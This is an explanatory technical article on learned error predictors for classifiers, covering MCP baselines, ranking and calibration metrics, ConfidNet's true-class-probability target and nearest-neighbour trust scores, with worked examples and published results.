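# Learned error predictors: models trained to forecast another model's mistakes

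## What an error predictor does and how it is scored

An error predictor estimates how likely another model's answer is to be wrong. That other model, called the base model, may be an image classifier for X-rays, a translation system or a language model that answers questions. The base model has finished training and stays frozen, so the error predictor adds an estimate to each answer without changing the answer itself. The operator uses the estimate to decide whether to act on the answer.

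For a classifier, the base model f takes an input x and returns one of K classes. Each test example has a correct class y, and its correctness label is 1 if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. An error predictor g takes x, usually along with internal information from the base model, and returns a score that should separate the 1s from the 0s. In some papers a higher score means an error is more likely, and in others it means an error is less likely, but flipping the sign converts one to the other. Developers can fit g on examples whose correct classes are known, but in use it has to work without correctness labels.

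Most classifiers already supply a crude score for free. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into .67, .24 and .09. The model predicts the class with the largest value, and that value, here .67, is the maximum class probability (MCP), also called the maximum softmax probability or the softmax response. MCP is still the usual measure of confidence. For example, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) keeps the predictions with the highest MCP and defers the rest.

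A system can respond to a low score in several ways. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, mention handing over to a human, switching to a back-up system with other sensors, or raising an alarm. The system can also abstain, or check the answer with a slower model. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), the deferred images go to a separate radiologist review, and the evaluation does not count them as correctly classified. This is the right way to count them, since someone still has to classify them. How well the human then does is a separate matter, which deferral systems also try to predict.

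The idea predates deep learning. In 1957, C. K. Chow analysed character recognition systems that could reject an input. In *Confidence estimation for machine translation* (2004), Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues tried various ways to decide whether a system's output was correct, for whole sentences and for single words, on data from a 2003 Chinese-to-English evaluation. Because a translation is seldom simply right or wrong, they first had to propose several definitions of "correct". For neural networks, the reference point is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It showed on vision, language and speech tasks that right answers tend to have a higher maximum class probability (MCP) than wrong ones, and proposed this as a baseline.

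### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An error predictor estimates whether a model's answer is wrong, while out-of-distribution detection estimates whether an input is unlike the training data. People often use one as a substitute for the other because networks do better, on average, on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. But a network can still get a familiar input wrong or an unfamiliar one right.

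*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassifies an unaltered test photograph of a frog, even though the photograph comes from the same collection as the training data. It correctly labels a photograph of a cat whose brightness was raised by a factor of four. The altered picture is clearly unfamiliar, since the same change cuts the network's accuracy on the test set from 93.7% to 37.9%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept the misclassified frog and reject the correctly classified cat.

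*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that MCP reflects doubt about which known label to assign, so it does not measure unfamiliarity either. A blurry image of an animal that could be a cat or a dog produces plenty of doubt but may be an ordinary input. An airplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier may produce none if it happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs.

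The remaining question is how accurate a model will be on a whole unlabelled dataset. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods for estimating this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. One method learns a confidence threshold from labelled data, then uses the share of new inputs above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. Even an exactly correct estimate may not help with a particular patient, because it does not identify which answers are wrong.

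### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The kinds of shift need separate names because they require different things of an error predictor.

*Corruption* changes the recording of a scene but not the scene itself, for example through noise, blur or a change of brightness. In a shift to a *new population*, the inputs come from a different source. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of scans from another hospital's machines and of an ape-or-bear classifier that meets breeds of ape absent from its training set. Yu and colleagues include a subtler case, a face dataset in which the blond people are mostly women during training and mostly men in the test. Corruption and new populations are both forms of covariate shift, in which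 the inputs change but each still belongs to one of the known classes, so the base model may well classify it correctly.

The classifier cannot be right about inputs from *new classes*. The ape-or-bear classifier of Jaeger and colleagues is also given a meerkat and a house number. Any answer it gives for these is wrong, so the ideal error predictor flags every such input. For these new inputs, being unfamiliar always means being misclassified.

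*Changed labels* are the reverse case. The inputs look the same, but the right answer for them is now different, as when a hospital lowers the blood-sugar reading at which it diagnoses diabetes. An error predictor fitted before the change can't detect it from the inputs. All four kinds of change can make both the error predictor and the base model less accurate, since both learned from the old data.

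### Measuring how well the scores sort the answers

Suppose a base model answers ten questions and gets seven right. An error predictor then scores each answer, with a higher score meaning a lower predicted chance of error. The right answers score .99, .95, .93, .85, .80, .70 and .50, and the wrong ones score .90, .60 and .40.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at .40 scores below all seven right ones, the one at .60 below six, and the one at .90 below three. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

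The AUROC describes the whole ordering and leaves open where to draw the line. Somebody has to choose a threshold, answer above it and abstain below it. Coverage is then the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the coverage step by step gives the following picture for some of the possible thresholds:

| Coverage | Answers kept | Wrong among them | Selective risk |
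|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 30% | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Withholding three answers cuts the risk from 30% to about 14%. Withholding three more raises it again, because the wrong answer with a confidence of .90 remains while correct answers are removed. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

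*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses a perfect ordering as its upper bound. With that ordering, a model with 70% accuracy could answer 70% of the inputs without a mistake, but answering any more would produce errors. The example's error rate of 1 in 7 at 70% coverage is therefore all shortfall from this bound.

Balanced accuracy measures performance at a single threshold. It is the average of the share of right answers the system keeps and the share of wrong answers it rejects. At 70% coverage, the system keeps 6 of the 7 right answers and rejects 2 of the 3 wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.76, which equals the AUROC here only by coincidence. Averaging the two shares matters because errors are usually rare. An error predictor that approves every answer would be correct on 70% of these cases, and on 98% if the base model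 were 98% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% either way.

AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the class to find. When the answers are checked from lowest score to highest, the three errors turn up at the first, third and seventh checks. Precision at those points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/7, which averages to 0.70. A random order would score about 0.30, the error rate.

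AUPR-Error is hard to compare between base models because it depends on the error rate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier got 1.69% of test images wrong, and MCP reached an AUROC of 97% and an AUPR-Error of 48%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their classifier got 20.7% wrong. MCP ranked the errors less well there, and its AUROC fell to 87%, but its AUPR-Error rose to 62% because there were twelve times as many errors.

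Jaeger and colleagues stress that AUROC can also mislead when methods alter the base model while producing a score, because each method is then scored on a different set of errors. A method that makes the classifier worse by adding easily caught mistakes can raise its AUROC. They recommend the AURC for such comparisons, because every extra mistake worsens a method's AURC. The problem does not arise when the base model is frozen.

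In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and froze it. The network got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong, and MCP detected those errors with an AUROC of 0.923. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, also had an AUROC of 0.923. Gogulapati used 1,000 separate labelled images to certify an entropy threshold for at most 5% risk. At that threshold, the entropy score accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. These results come from one network on clean data, so they represent only the easy case.

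Rounding can also spoil a ranking. Very confident networks produce softmax values so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which ties those answers. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers, though the classifier and its accuracy were the same. Rounding may partly explain a weak MCP baseline in a published comparison.

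### Why calibration is a separate matter

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers with a score of .8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The measures in the previous section don't depend on calibration because they use only the order of the scores.

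Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If all ten answers in the example had a score of .70, calibration would be perfect, since 70% are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold would be useful. Halving the original scores would make calibration very poor but leave the AUROC at 16/21. The MNIST classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel is close to the second case. Its mean MCP on wrong answers was 86%, far too high to read as a probability of being correct, but its ordering was excellent.

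Calibration matters when someone weighs a score of .9 against how bad a mistake would be. A system that only has to withhold the riskiest fifth of its answers needs scores that rank the answers well by risk, and a cut-off chosen on labelled examples.

In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) show that optimising calibration instead of ranking can lead to worse decisions. An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers and stops computing as soon as one of them is confident enough. Kubaty and colleagues calibrated the exits of a network trained on CIFAR-100, then made them overconfident in one version and underconfident in another. The overconfident version had a much higher ECE than the calibrated one but gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation. Many researchers had assumed that better-calibrated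 exits would make better stopping decisions.

They then trained small add-on models to predict directly whether stopping was the right decision, and scored these predictions by AUROC. At a quarter of the full computing budget, the same type of network reached 71.4% accuracy as trained, 71.9% after calibration and 73.3% with the add-on models. The ECE was 0.21, 0.02 and 0.15 respectively, so the most accurate version was far from the best calibrated. The AUROC was 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86, rising in the same order as accuracy.

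Some of this is specific to early-exit networks, where stopping counts as right if the current answer is correct or if no later exit would do better. More computation doesn't help on an input that every exit gets wrong, but calibrated confidence is low on such inputs and so sends them through the whole network. The result therefore does not show that calibration harms an ordinary classifier, though it is a good reason not to treat a low ECE as evidence of good decisions.

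Rabanser and Papernot make the more general argument for ordinary classifiers. Many calibration methods pass the score through a function that never reverses the order of two answers, so at any given coverage the system accepts the same answers and selective risk stays the same. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, divides all logits by one constant, which can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with three architectures, it consistently improved the ECE but left the distance to the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. To separate right answers from wrong ones better than MCP does, a score needs information that the largest softmax value leaves out. That information can come from other networks or from the base model's own hidden layers.

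## Learning to predict the probability given to the true class

In 2019, Corbière and colleagues proposed a new training target for error predictors, which makes use of the correct classes of the training examples. Their quantity, the true class probability (TCP), is the softmax value that the base model gives to the correct class:

TCP(x, y) = p_y

If the model's answer is right, the correct class has the largest softmax value, so the true class probability (TCP) equals the maximum class probability (MCP). If the answer is wrong, TCP is smaller than MCP because the largest value belongs to a wrong class. Replacing MCP with TCP therefore leaves the score of every right answer unchanged and lowers the score of every wrong one. A right answer that MCP scores above a wrong one also scores above it under TCP, so the AUROC cannot fall.

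Scoring answers by TCP instead of MCP lowers the scores of confident errors most, and these are the errors that MCP ranks worst. Softmax values sum to one, so the TCP of a wrong answer is at most 1 − MCP. An error with an MCP of .95 has a TCP of .05 or less, while an error with an MCP of .50 may have a TCP of almost .50. Corbière and colleagues plotted both scores for VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 test images. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably under MCP and barely at all under TCP.

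Nobody can compute TCP for a new input, though, because that requires knowing the correct class. A working system has to use a second model's estimate of TCP, which may separate correct answers from wrong ones much less cleanly than the true TCP does in the plot.

### Two guarantees and the gap between them

A classifier with K classes is always right when the true class probability (TCP) is above 1/2 and always wrong when TCP is below 1/K.

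Both proofs use only the fact that the softmax values sum to one. If the correct class has a value above 1/2, the other classes together have less than 1/2, so none of them can have the largest value and the model predicts the correct class. If the correct class has a value below 1/K, the other K − 1 classes sum to more than (K − 1)/K. Their average is then above 1/K, so at least one of them has a larger value than the correct class, and the model predicts something else.

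When TCP is between 1/K and 1/2, it does not by itself determine whether the model's answer is right. For example, a model with three classes might give the correct class .40. Its answer is right if the other two classes get .35 and .25, but wrong if they get .45 and .15.

The undecided range grows with the number of classes. It runs from .1 to .5 for ten classes and from .001 to .5 for a thousand. In practice, Corbière and colleagues found very few answers in this range where correct and wrong predictions overlap, and offered overconfidence as a possible explanation. An overconfident network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the correct class gets either almost all of it or almost none. If that is the reason, the clean separation depends partly on a defect of the network. Flattening the softmax values with temperature scaling would move more answers into the undecided range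 without changing any predictions.

Corbière and colleagues also defined a normalised variant, which divides TCP by MCP:

TCP^r(x, y) = p_y / p_ŷ

Here ŷ is the predicted class. In the example with three classes, the right answer gets .40/.40 = 1 and the wrong one .40/.45 = .89. Every right answer gets exactly 1 and every wrong one less than 1, so no value is ambiguous. But a predictor has to output the same number for all right answers, easy and hard alike, which may be more difficult to learn.

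### How ConfidNet works

Corbière and colleagues trained a network, ConfidNet, to estimate the true class probability (TCP). They first trained an ordinary classifier and froze it. They then ran the training images through it and recorded the softmax value of the correct class for each image, to use as ConfidNet's training targets.

ConfidNet passes the features from the classifier's penultimate layer through five fully connected layers, the last of which uses a sigmoid to output a single number between 0 and 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Corbière gives the inner layers 400 units each and reports that the number of layers matters little. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, three layers were enough to beat MCP.

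Training minimises the squared difference between the output ĉ and the target, averaged over N images:

L = (1/N) Σ_i (ĉ(x_i) − TCP(x_i, y_i))²

Suppose ConfidNet outputs .90 for two images. On one, the classifier was right with a TCP of .98, and the penalty is .08² = .0064. On the other, it was wrong with a TCP of .03, and the penalty is .87² = .76, more than a hundred times as large. Errors therefore weigh heavily even when they are few. Corbière trained ConfidNet for 100 passes over the data and kept the version with the best AUPR-Error on validation images. It was trained on the same images as the classifier, which matters because a classifier makes few errors on the images it learned from.

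The last step is to fine-tune the features, which were trained to tell classes apart and may lack information that would reveal an error. Adjusting them in the classifier itself would change its answers, and therefore the errors to predict. Corbière and colleagues instead copied the encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, and trained the copy together with ConfidNet's own layers, leaving the original unchanged. To keep the copy close to the original, they used a very low learning rate and switched off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units. Fine-tuning with dropout on brought no improvement.

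Copying the encoder makes a large difference to both computation and performance. It doubles the computation because every image goes through two encoders, whereas ConfidNet without the copy only adds a few small layers to the classifier. The journal version of the study, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), reports an AUPR-Error on CIFAR-100 of 71.3% before fine-tuning and 73.6% after it. MCP also scored 71.3%, so on that dataset ConfidNet without the copy did no better than MCP by this measure. On CIFAR-10, Corbière's thesis gives 48.4% for MCP, 50.2% for ConfidNet without the copied encoder and 53.7% with it, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the copy.

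### Results from 2019

The 2019 study compared ConfidNet with MCP and two other scores, Monte Carlo dropout and the trust score. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, runs the same image through the network many times, and takes the entropy of the averaged softmax output. The trust score compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CamVid. On MNIST, the study used both a network with one hidden layer and a small convolutional network. CamVid consists of road scenes in which the model classifies every pixel, for instance as road, building or pedestrian. The figures are percentages.

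| Dataset | AUPR-Error: MCP | AUPR-Error: Monte Carlo dropout | AUPR-Error: trust score | AUPR-Error: ConfidNet | AUROC: MCP | AUROC: ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 37.70 | 38.22 | 52.18 | 57.37 | 97.13 | 97.83 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 35.05 | 38.50 | 35.88 | 45.89 | 98.63 | 98.82 |
| SVHN | 48.18 | 43.87 | 43.32 | 50.72 | 93.20 | 93.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 46.40 | 38.10 | 49.94 | 91.53 | 92.12 |
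| CIFAR-100 | 71.99 | 72.59 | 66.82 | 73.68 | 85.67 | 86.28 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 49.35 | 20.42 | 50.51 | 84.42 | 85.02 |

ConfidNet had the highest AUPR-Error on every dataset. Its lead over MCP was large on MNIST and between 1.7 and 4.6 points on the other datasets. The MNIST figures are based on only about 90 errors, since the convolutional network classified 99.1% of the 10,000 test images correctly. ConfidNet's lead over MCP in AUROC was between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

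The paper also reports a measure closer to what an operator would notice, which is the share of wrong answers the system keeps when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the right ones. ConfidNet kept fewer errors than MCP on both datasets, but still kept 44.9% on CIFAR-10 (against 47.5% for MCP) and 63.0% on CIFAR-100 (against 67.9%).

The 2020 version repeated the image classification tests five times and reported averages with their spread. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 53.7% (± 0.6) for ConfidNet and 48.4% (± 0.7) for MCP, and on CIFAR-100 it was 73.6% (± 0.6) against 71.3% (± 0.4). These gains are well beyond the spread, but the gain in AUROC on SVHN, 93.15% against 92.93%, is not much larger than the spread of about 0.15 on each figure. Monte Carlo dropout did better than ConfidNet on average selective risk on CIFAR-100, 10.1% against 10.8%, though averaging many passes also changes the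 predictions, so the two methods did not rank the same set of errors.

The fine-tuned version of ConfidNet needs a second encoder, so a fair comparison is with a pair of classifiers. In his thesis, Corbière averaged the outputs of two separately trained networks and used the MCP of the average. ConfidNet reached an AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10, against 92.3% for the pair, and 87.0% against 86.4% on CIFAR-100. Its lead in AUPR-Error was wider, at 54.0% against 48.8% on CIFAR-10. But AUPR-Error falls when errors are rarer, and two averaged networks usually make fewer mistakes than one, so AUROC is the fairer measure. ConfidNet has a small advantage in AUROC, though the pair would probably classify more accurately.

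In one of the thesis's failure cases, the classifier read a blurred 3 from SVHN as a 9 with an MCP of .93. The true TCP can't have been more than .07, but ConfidNet estimated .74. That is lower than the MCP but still much too high to flag the answer at an ordinary threshold.

### What a perfectly trained ConfidNet outputs

More data and a larger network would bring ConfidNet's output closer to the value that minimizes its loss, but that value is not the probability that the classifier is right.

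The same input can have different correct labels in different cases, as when a blurred photograph could show a cat or a dog. Let η_k be the chance that class k is correct for a given input, and p_k the softmax value the classifier gives to that class. With probability η_k the target is p_k, so an output c has the expected loss

Σ_k η_k (c − p_k)²

The derivative with respect to c is 2(c − Σ_k η_k p_k), which is zero when

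c = Σ_k η_k p_k

A perfectly trained ConfidNet outputs the sum over all classes of the chance that the class is correct times the probability the classifier gives it. The best score for ranking answers is instead η_ŷ, the chance that the predicted class is correct. Regression can recover this score if its target is the classifier's loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that the optimal solution of squared-error regression on that loss is the expected loss for each input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the chance of an error, 1 − η_ŷ.

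The two quantities can rank answers differently. Suppose there are five classes and the classifier is ideal, so its softmax values equal the true probability of each class.

| Label chances and model outputs | Chance the answer is right | MCP | Ideal TCP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (.5, .5, 0, 0, 0) | .5 | .5 | .5² + .5² = .50 |
| (.6, .1, .1, .1, .1) | .6 | .6 | .6² + 4 × .1² = .40 |

The TCP estimate is higher for the answer that is wrong more often. If the two kinds of input were equally common and the system answered only half of all inputs, its error rate would be 50% when ranking by the ideal TCP estimate and 40% when ranking by MCP. Answering everything would give 45%, so abstaining based on the TCP estimate would raise the error rate. This happens because the ideal TCP estimate is a sum of squares, which is higher when the remaining probability sits on one rival class than when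 it is spread over four, but how often the answer is right depends only on the top class's probability.

In the example, an answer that is right 60% of the time gets a score of .40, so the estimate is not a calibrated probability. In Corbière's thesis, ConfidNet's scores for the CIFAR-100 network had an expected calibration error of 15.6%, compared with 22.4% for MCP and 5.2% for MCP after temperature scaling.

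With an ideal classifier, only doubtful answers are misranked. If the top class has a probability of .9, the other classes add between almost 0 and .01 to the sum of squares, so the score lies between .81 and .82. At .6, it lies between .36 and .52. Real classifiers also misrank answers because their softmax values are not the true chances. If a model choosing between two classes gives .99 to an answer that is right 60% of the time, the ideal estimate is .6 × .99 + .4 × .01 = .60. If it gives .6 to an answer that is right 70% of the time, the ideal estimate is .7 × .6 + .3 × .4 = .54. The overconfident answer ranks higher, although it is wrong more often. If the model always put all its probability on one class, the estimate would equal η_ŷ and this misranking would disappear. It is therefore worst when a model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

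A score that needs no training gives an estimate of how much this flaw matters in practice. *DOCTOR* (2021) includes a rule that rejects answers when the sum of the squared softmax values is too small, and a perfect ConfidNet would output this same sum for an ideal classifier. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tested the sum on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written class names. Over 13 datasets its average AUROC was 81.6%, against 81.8% for the largest softmax value, so the two scores ranked answers almost equally well, at least for this model. The flaw in the target is probably small compared with the error in estimating the target.

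### Finer information against the right question

An alternative is to train on correctness labels. With the usual loss for such labels, binary cross-entropy, a perfectly trained predictor would also output the probability that the answer is right. Corbière and colleagues trained the same network this way, and it did worse than with TCP. On CIFAR-10 the AUPR-Error was 47.95% with correctness labels, 48.78% with the normalised variant and 49.94% with TCP. On CamVid the figures were 48.96%, 51.35% and 50.51%, in the same order. They also tried a loss that concentrates on hard examples and one that directly penalises misordered pairs. In the 2020 version's results, both did worse than TCP on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

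They attributed this to TCP carrying finer information than a correctness label. The label is the same for a narrow miss, with .45 for the wrong class and .40 for the right one, as for an error in which the right class got .01. They compared this to knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns better from a large network's full set of probabilities than from the labels alone.

TCP also gives correct predictions graded targets, which may matter more. If a classifier gets 99 of 100 training images right, the targets for those 99 are its own MCP. A network trained on them learns to reproduce the classifier's confidence even if it learns nothing about errors. With correctness labels, those 99 targets are all 1, so a network can reach a low loss by predicting that every answer is correct. If this explanation is right, TCP's advantage should shrink as errors become more common.

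A much larger test supports the finding that TCP is a better training target than correctness. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, trained error predictors on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in a thousand classes. The base model was a vision transformer with 83.9% accuracy on the validation images, and the predictor was a fine-tuned copy of it. Trained on correctness labels with cross-entropy, the predictor had an AUROC of 51.6%, hardly better than guessing. Trained on TCP, it reached 60.1%, which is better but still poor. The comparison did not include MCP, so it is unclear whether either predictor improved on the classifier's own confidence, which needs no extra training.

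Luo and colleagues also reported that the TCP predictor caught none of the errors, but this was largely due to their threshold. They counted an answer as untrustworthy only if its estimated TCP was below 1/K, which is .001 for a thousand classes. Answers whose true TCP is below 1/K are guaranteed to be wrong, but an estimate almost never gets that low. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of .1, the TCP predictor also caught no errors, although its AUROC was 92.1%. It is therefore better to choose ConfidNet's threshold on labelled examples than to take it from the guarantees.

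The steep slope loss replaces cross-entropy but keeps the correctness labels. It pushes right and wrong answers towards opposite ends of the scale, with a steeper penalty for the wrong ones. It raised the AUROC on ImageNet to 73.7%, well above the TCP predictor, so the correctness labels don't fully explain the poor result with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the steep slope loss and TCP were almost equal, at 92.2% and 92.1%.

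The other half of the account, that TCP's advantage shrinks when errors are common, has some support from Lafon and colleagues, whose co-author Nicolas Thome also worked on ConfidNet. They used CLIP on tasks it had never been trained on, where it made many errors and averaged only 62.7% accuracy. They trained the same error predictor in two ways, and the results reversed the 2019 ranking. Squared-error regression on the model's loss, the approach to which they assign ConfidNet, gave an AUROC of 84.8% on ImageNet and 95.1% on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy on correctness labels gave 88.6% and 97.7%, and giving extra weight to the rarer label raised these to 89.5% and 98.3%.

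The CamVid results fit this account less well. Every pixel is an example, so there are many errors to learn from, yet correctness labels still did worse than TCP. The normalised variant did best, and it gives all right answers the same target, as correctness labels do. The datasets also differ in the base model and the predictor's inputs, so the number of errors is unlikely to be the only cause.

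Lafon and colleagues found that a predictor's inputs can matter more than what it is trained to predict. On ImageNet, a ConfidNet-style predictor that received only CLIP's image features had an AUROC of 78.7%, below the 80.8% of CLIP's largest softmax value. Image features do not include the class names that CLIP chose among. A predictor that also received the text features of the predicted class, and was trained on correctness labels, reached 88.8%. ConfidNet does not have this problem with an ordinary classifier, because the classes are fixed and the penultimate features already determine the softmax values.

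Researchers are still revising the target. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a study of music recognition, keeps ConfidNet's frozen classifier and added regression layers but changes the quantity they learn, on the grounds that the method's effectiveness depends critically on it. A developer with a few hundred errors to learn from has reason to start with TCP, and one with many thousands should also try correctness labels. MCP belongs in the comparison in both cases, because it needs no additional training and trained predictors have only narrowly beaten it on some datasets.

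## Trust scores from the nearest training examples

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a trust score that, instead of using a trained network like ConfidNet, compares each new input with stored examples whose correct classes are known. If a classifier labels a picture as a cat but the most similar stored pictures show dogs, its answer is suspect. The score needs only the predicted class from the base model, so it also works with a random forest or a model that outputs only its answers.

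### Computing the score

The first step removes stray examples from each class. For every stored example, the algorithm finds the smallest ball around it that contains k examples of the same class. A large radius means the example sits in a sparse region. The algorithm then drops the fraction α of the class with the largest radii. In a class of 1,000 examples with α = 1/8, it drops 125. Jiang and colleagues fixed k at 10 and chose α for each dataset by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data.

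Without this step, a single bad example can decide the score. Suppose a picture of a cat is at distance 2 from the nearest stored cat and distance 3 from the nearest real dog. If another cat picture, mislabelled as a dog, is at distance 0.5, the nearest "dog" is closer than the nearest cat. The mislabelled picture is far from the other dogs, so its radius is large and the filter is likely to drop it.

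The second step divides two distances, each measured to the closest example that survived the filter:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

| Distance to nearest other class | Distance to predicted class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 103 | 100 | 1.03 |

A score above 1, as at the first point, means that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest retained example, would choose the same class as the base model. At the second point, the predicted class is four times as far away as another class, so the answer is probably wrong. The score ranges from zero to infinity and is not a probability. It is infinite for any stored example that the base model classifies correctly, because the distance to the predicted class is zero. Developers therefore have to test the score on other data.

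### Unfamiliar inputs

The third point is far from every stored example. Its score of 1.03 means that the two classes are about equally far away, which is a reason for doubt. But an ordinary input on the border between two classes, at distances 1.03 and 1.00, gets the same score. Dividing one distance by the other cancels their absolute size, so the score doesn't reflect how far the third point is from the training data.

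For inputs far from the training data, the trust score usually approaches 1. If every example of each class has an example of the other class within distance 10, an input's distances to the two classes can differ by at most 10. An input at distance 100 from the predicted class would then score between 0.9 and 1.1. A system that answers only when the score is above 1.2 would withhold its answer. But if the system used the score to rank answers by risk, it would treat this input as safer than every familiar input that scores below 0.9.

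An unfamiliar input can get a high score. Suppose a classifier knows only horses and cars, and stored pictures of horses are typically 0.5 apart. A zebra is at distance 4 from the horses and 12 from the cars, so the classifier's wrong answer, "horse", scores 12/4 = 3, twice the score of the first point in the table.

The method in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) uses absolute distance, accepting an answer if enough stored examples lie within a fixed distance of the new input. With a distance limit of 10, the third point fails this test. But a count that ignores class labels would accept the second point, so the ratio and the count catch different problems.

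### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved that the base model agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier when the trust score is high enough and disagrees when it is low enough. The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable class for an input, and no classifier can be more accurate.

The proof assumes that the examples of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the data, and that the share of scattered noise is smaller than α. It also assumes that the density changes in a regular way at the edge of each dense region and that the region does not become arbitrarily thin. Finally, it requires enough independently drawn examples and a value of k in a suitable range.

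The most important assumption links distance to probability. For some margin γ, whenever the distance to class i is less than 1 − γ times the distance to class j, class i must be the more probable of the two. With enough examples, the theorem then says the following, with high probability, for all inputs and classifiers at once:

- If the score is below 1 − γ, the base model disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier.
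- If the score is above 1/(1 − γ), it agrees.

For γ = .2 the limits are .8 and 1.25, so the theorem gives a conclusion for the first two points in the table but not for the third. With fewer examples, the estimates of the dense regions are less accurate and the limits move further from 1.

Most of the proof concerns how accurately the filter recovers the dense regions. In the last step, if the predicted class is closer to the input than the nearest other class by the margin, it is closer than every other class by the margin. The assumption then makes it the most probable class. The guarantee therefore depends on the distance measure, and it fails where closeness is a poor indicator of class.

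A prediction can also match the Bayes-optimal classifier's and still be wrong. If three classes have probabilities of .40, .35 and .25 for some input, the best possible answer is wrong 60% of the time, and the trust score can still be high. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the theorem identifies unreasonable decisions but isn't guaranteed to predict misclassification.

The trust score is also used in conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate holds on average but may be much lower for some kinds of input. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the score to identify inputs on which the base model probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, to bring the rate closer to the target both for these inputs and for the rest.

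### The 2018 experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested trust scores on five tabular datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each. In every run they used half of the data to compute trust scores and the other half to test them. They ranked the test answers by score and measured the accuracy among the highest-ranked answers and the error rate among the lowest-ranked ones. The trust score consistently did better than the base model's own confidence on both measures.

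The trust score also beat a simpler ratio, the distance to the closest class divided by the distance to the second closest. This ratio ignores the base model's answer. It gives 2/3 and 1/4 for the first two points in the table, so the second looks like the clearer case, even though the base model chose the distant class there.

A second experiment tested trust scores at several stages of training a neural network on a small set of handwritten digits. The scores' advantage over the network's confidence shrank as the network became more accurate.

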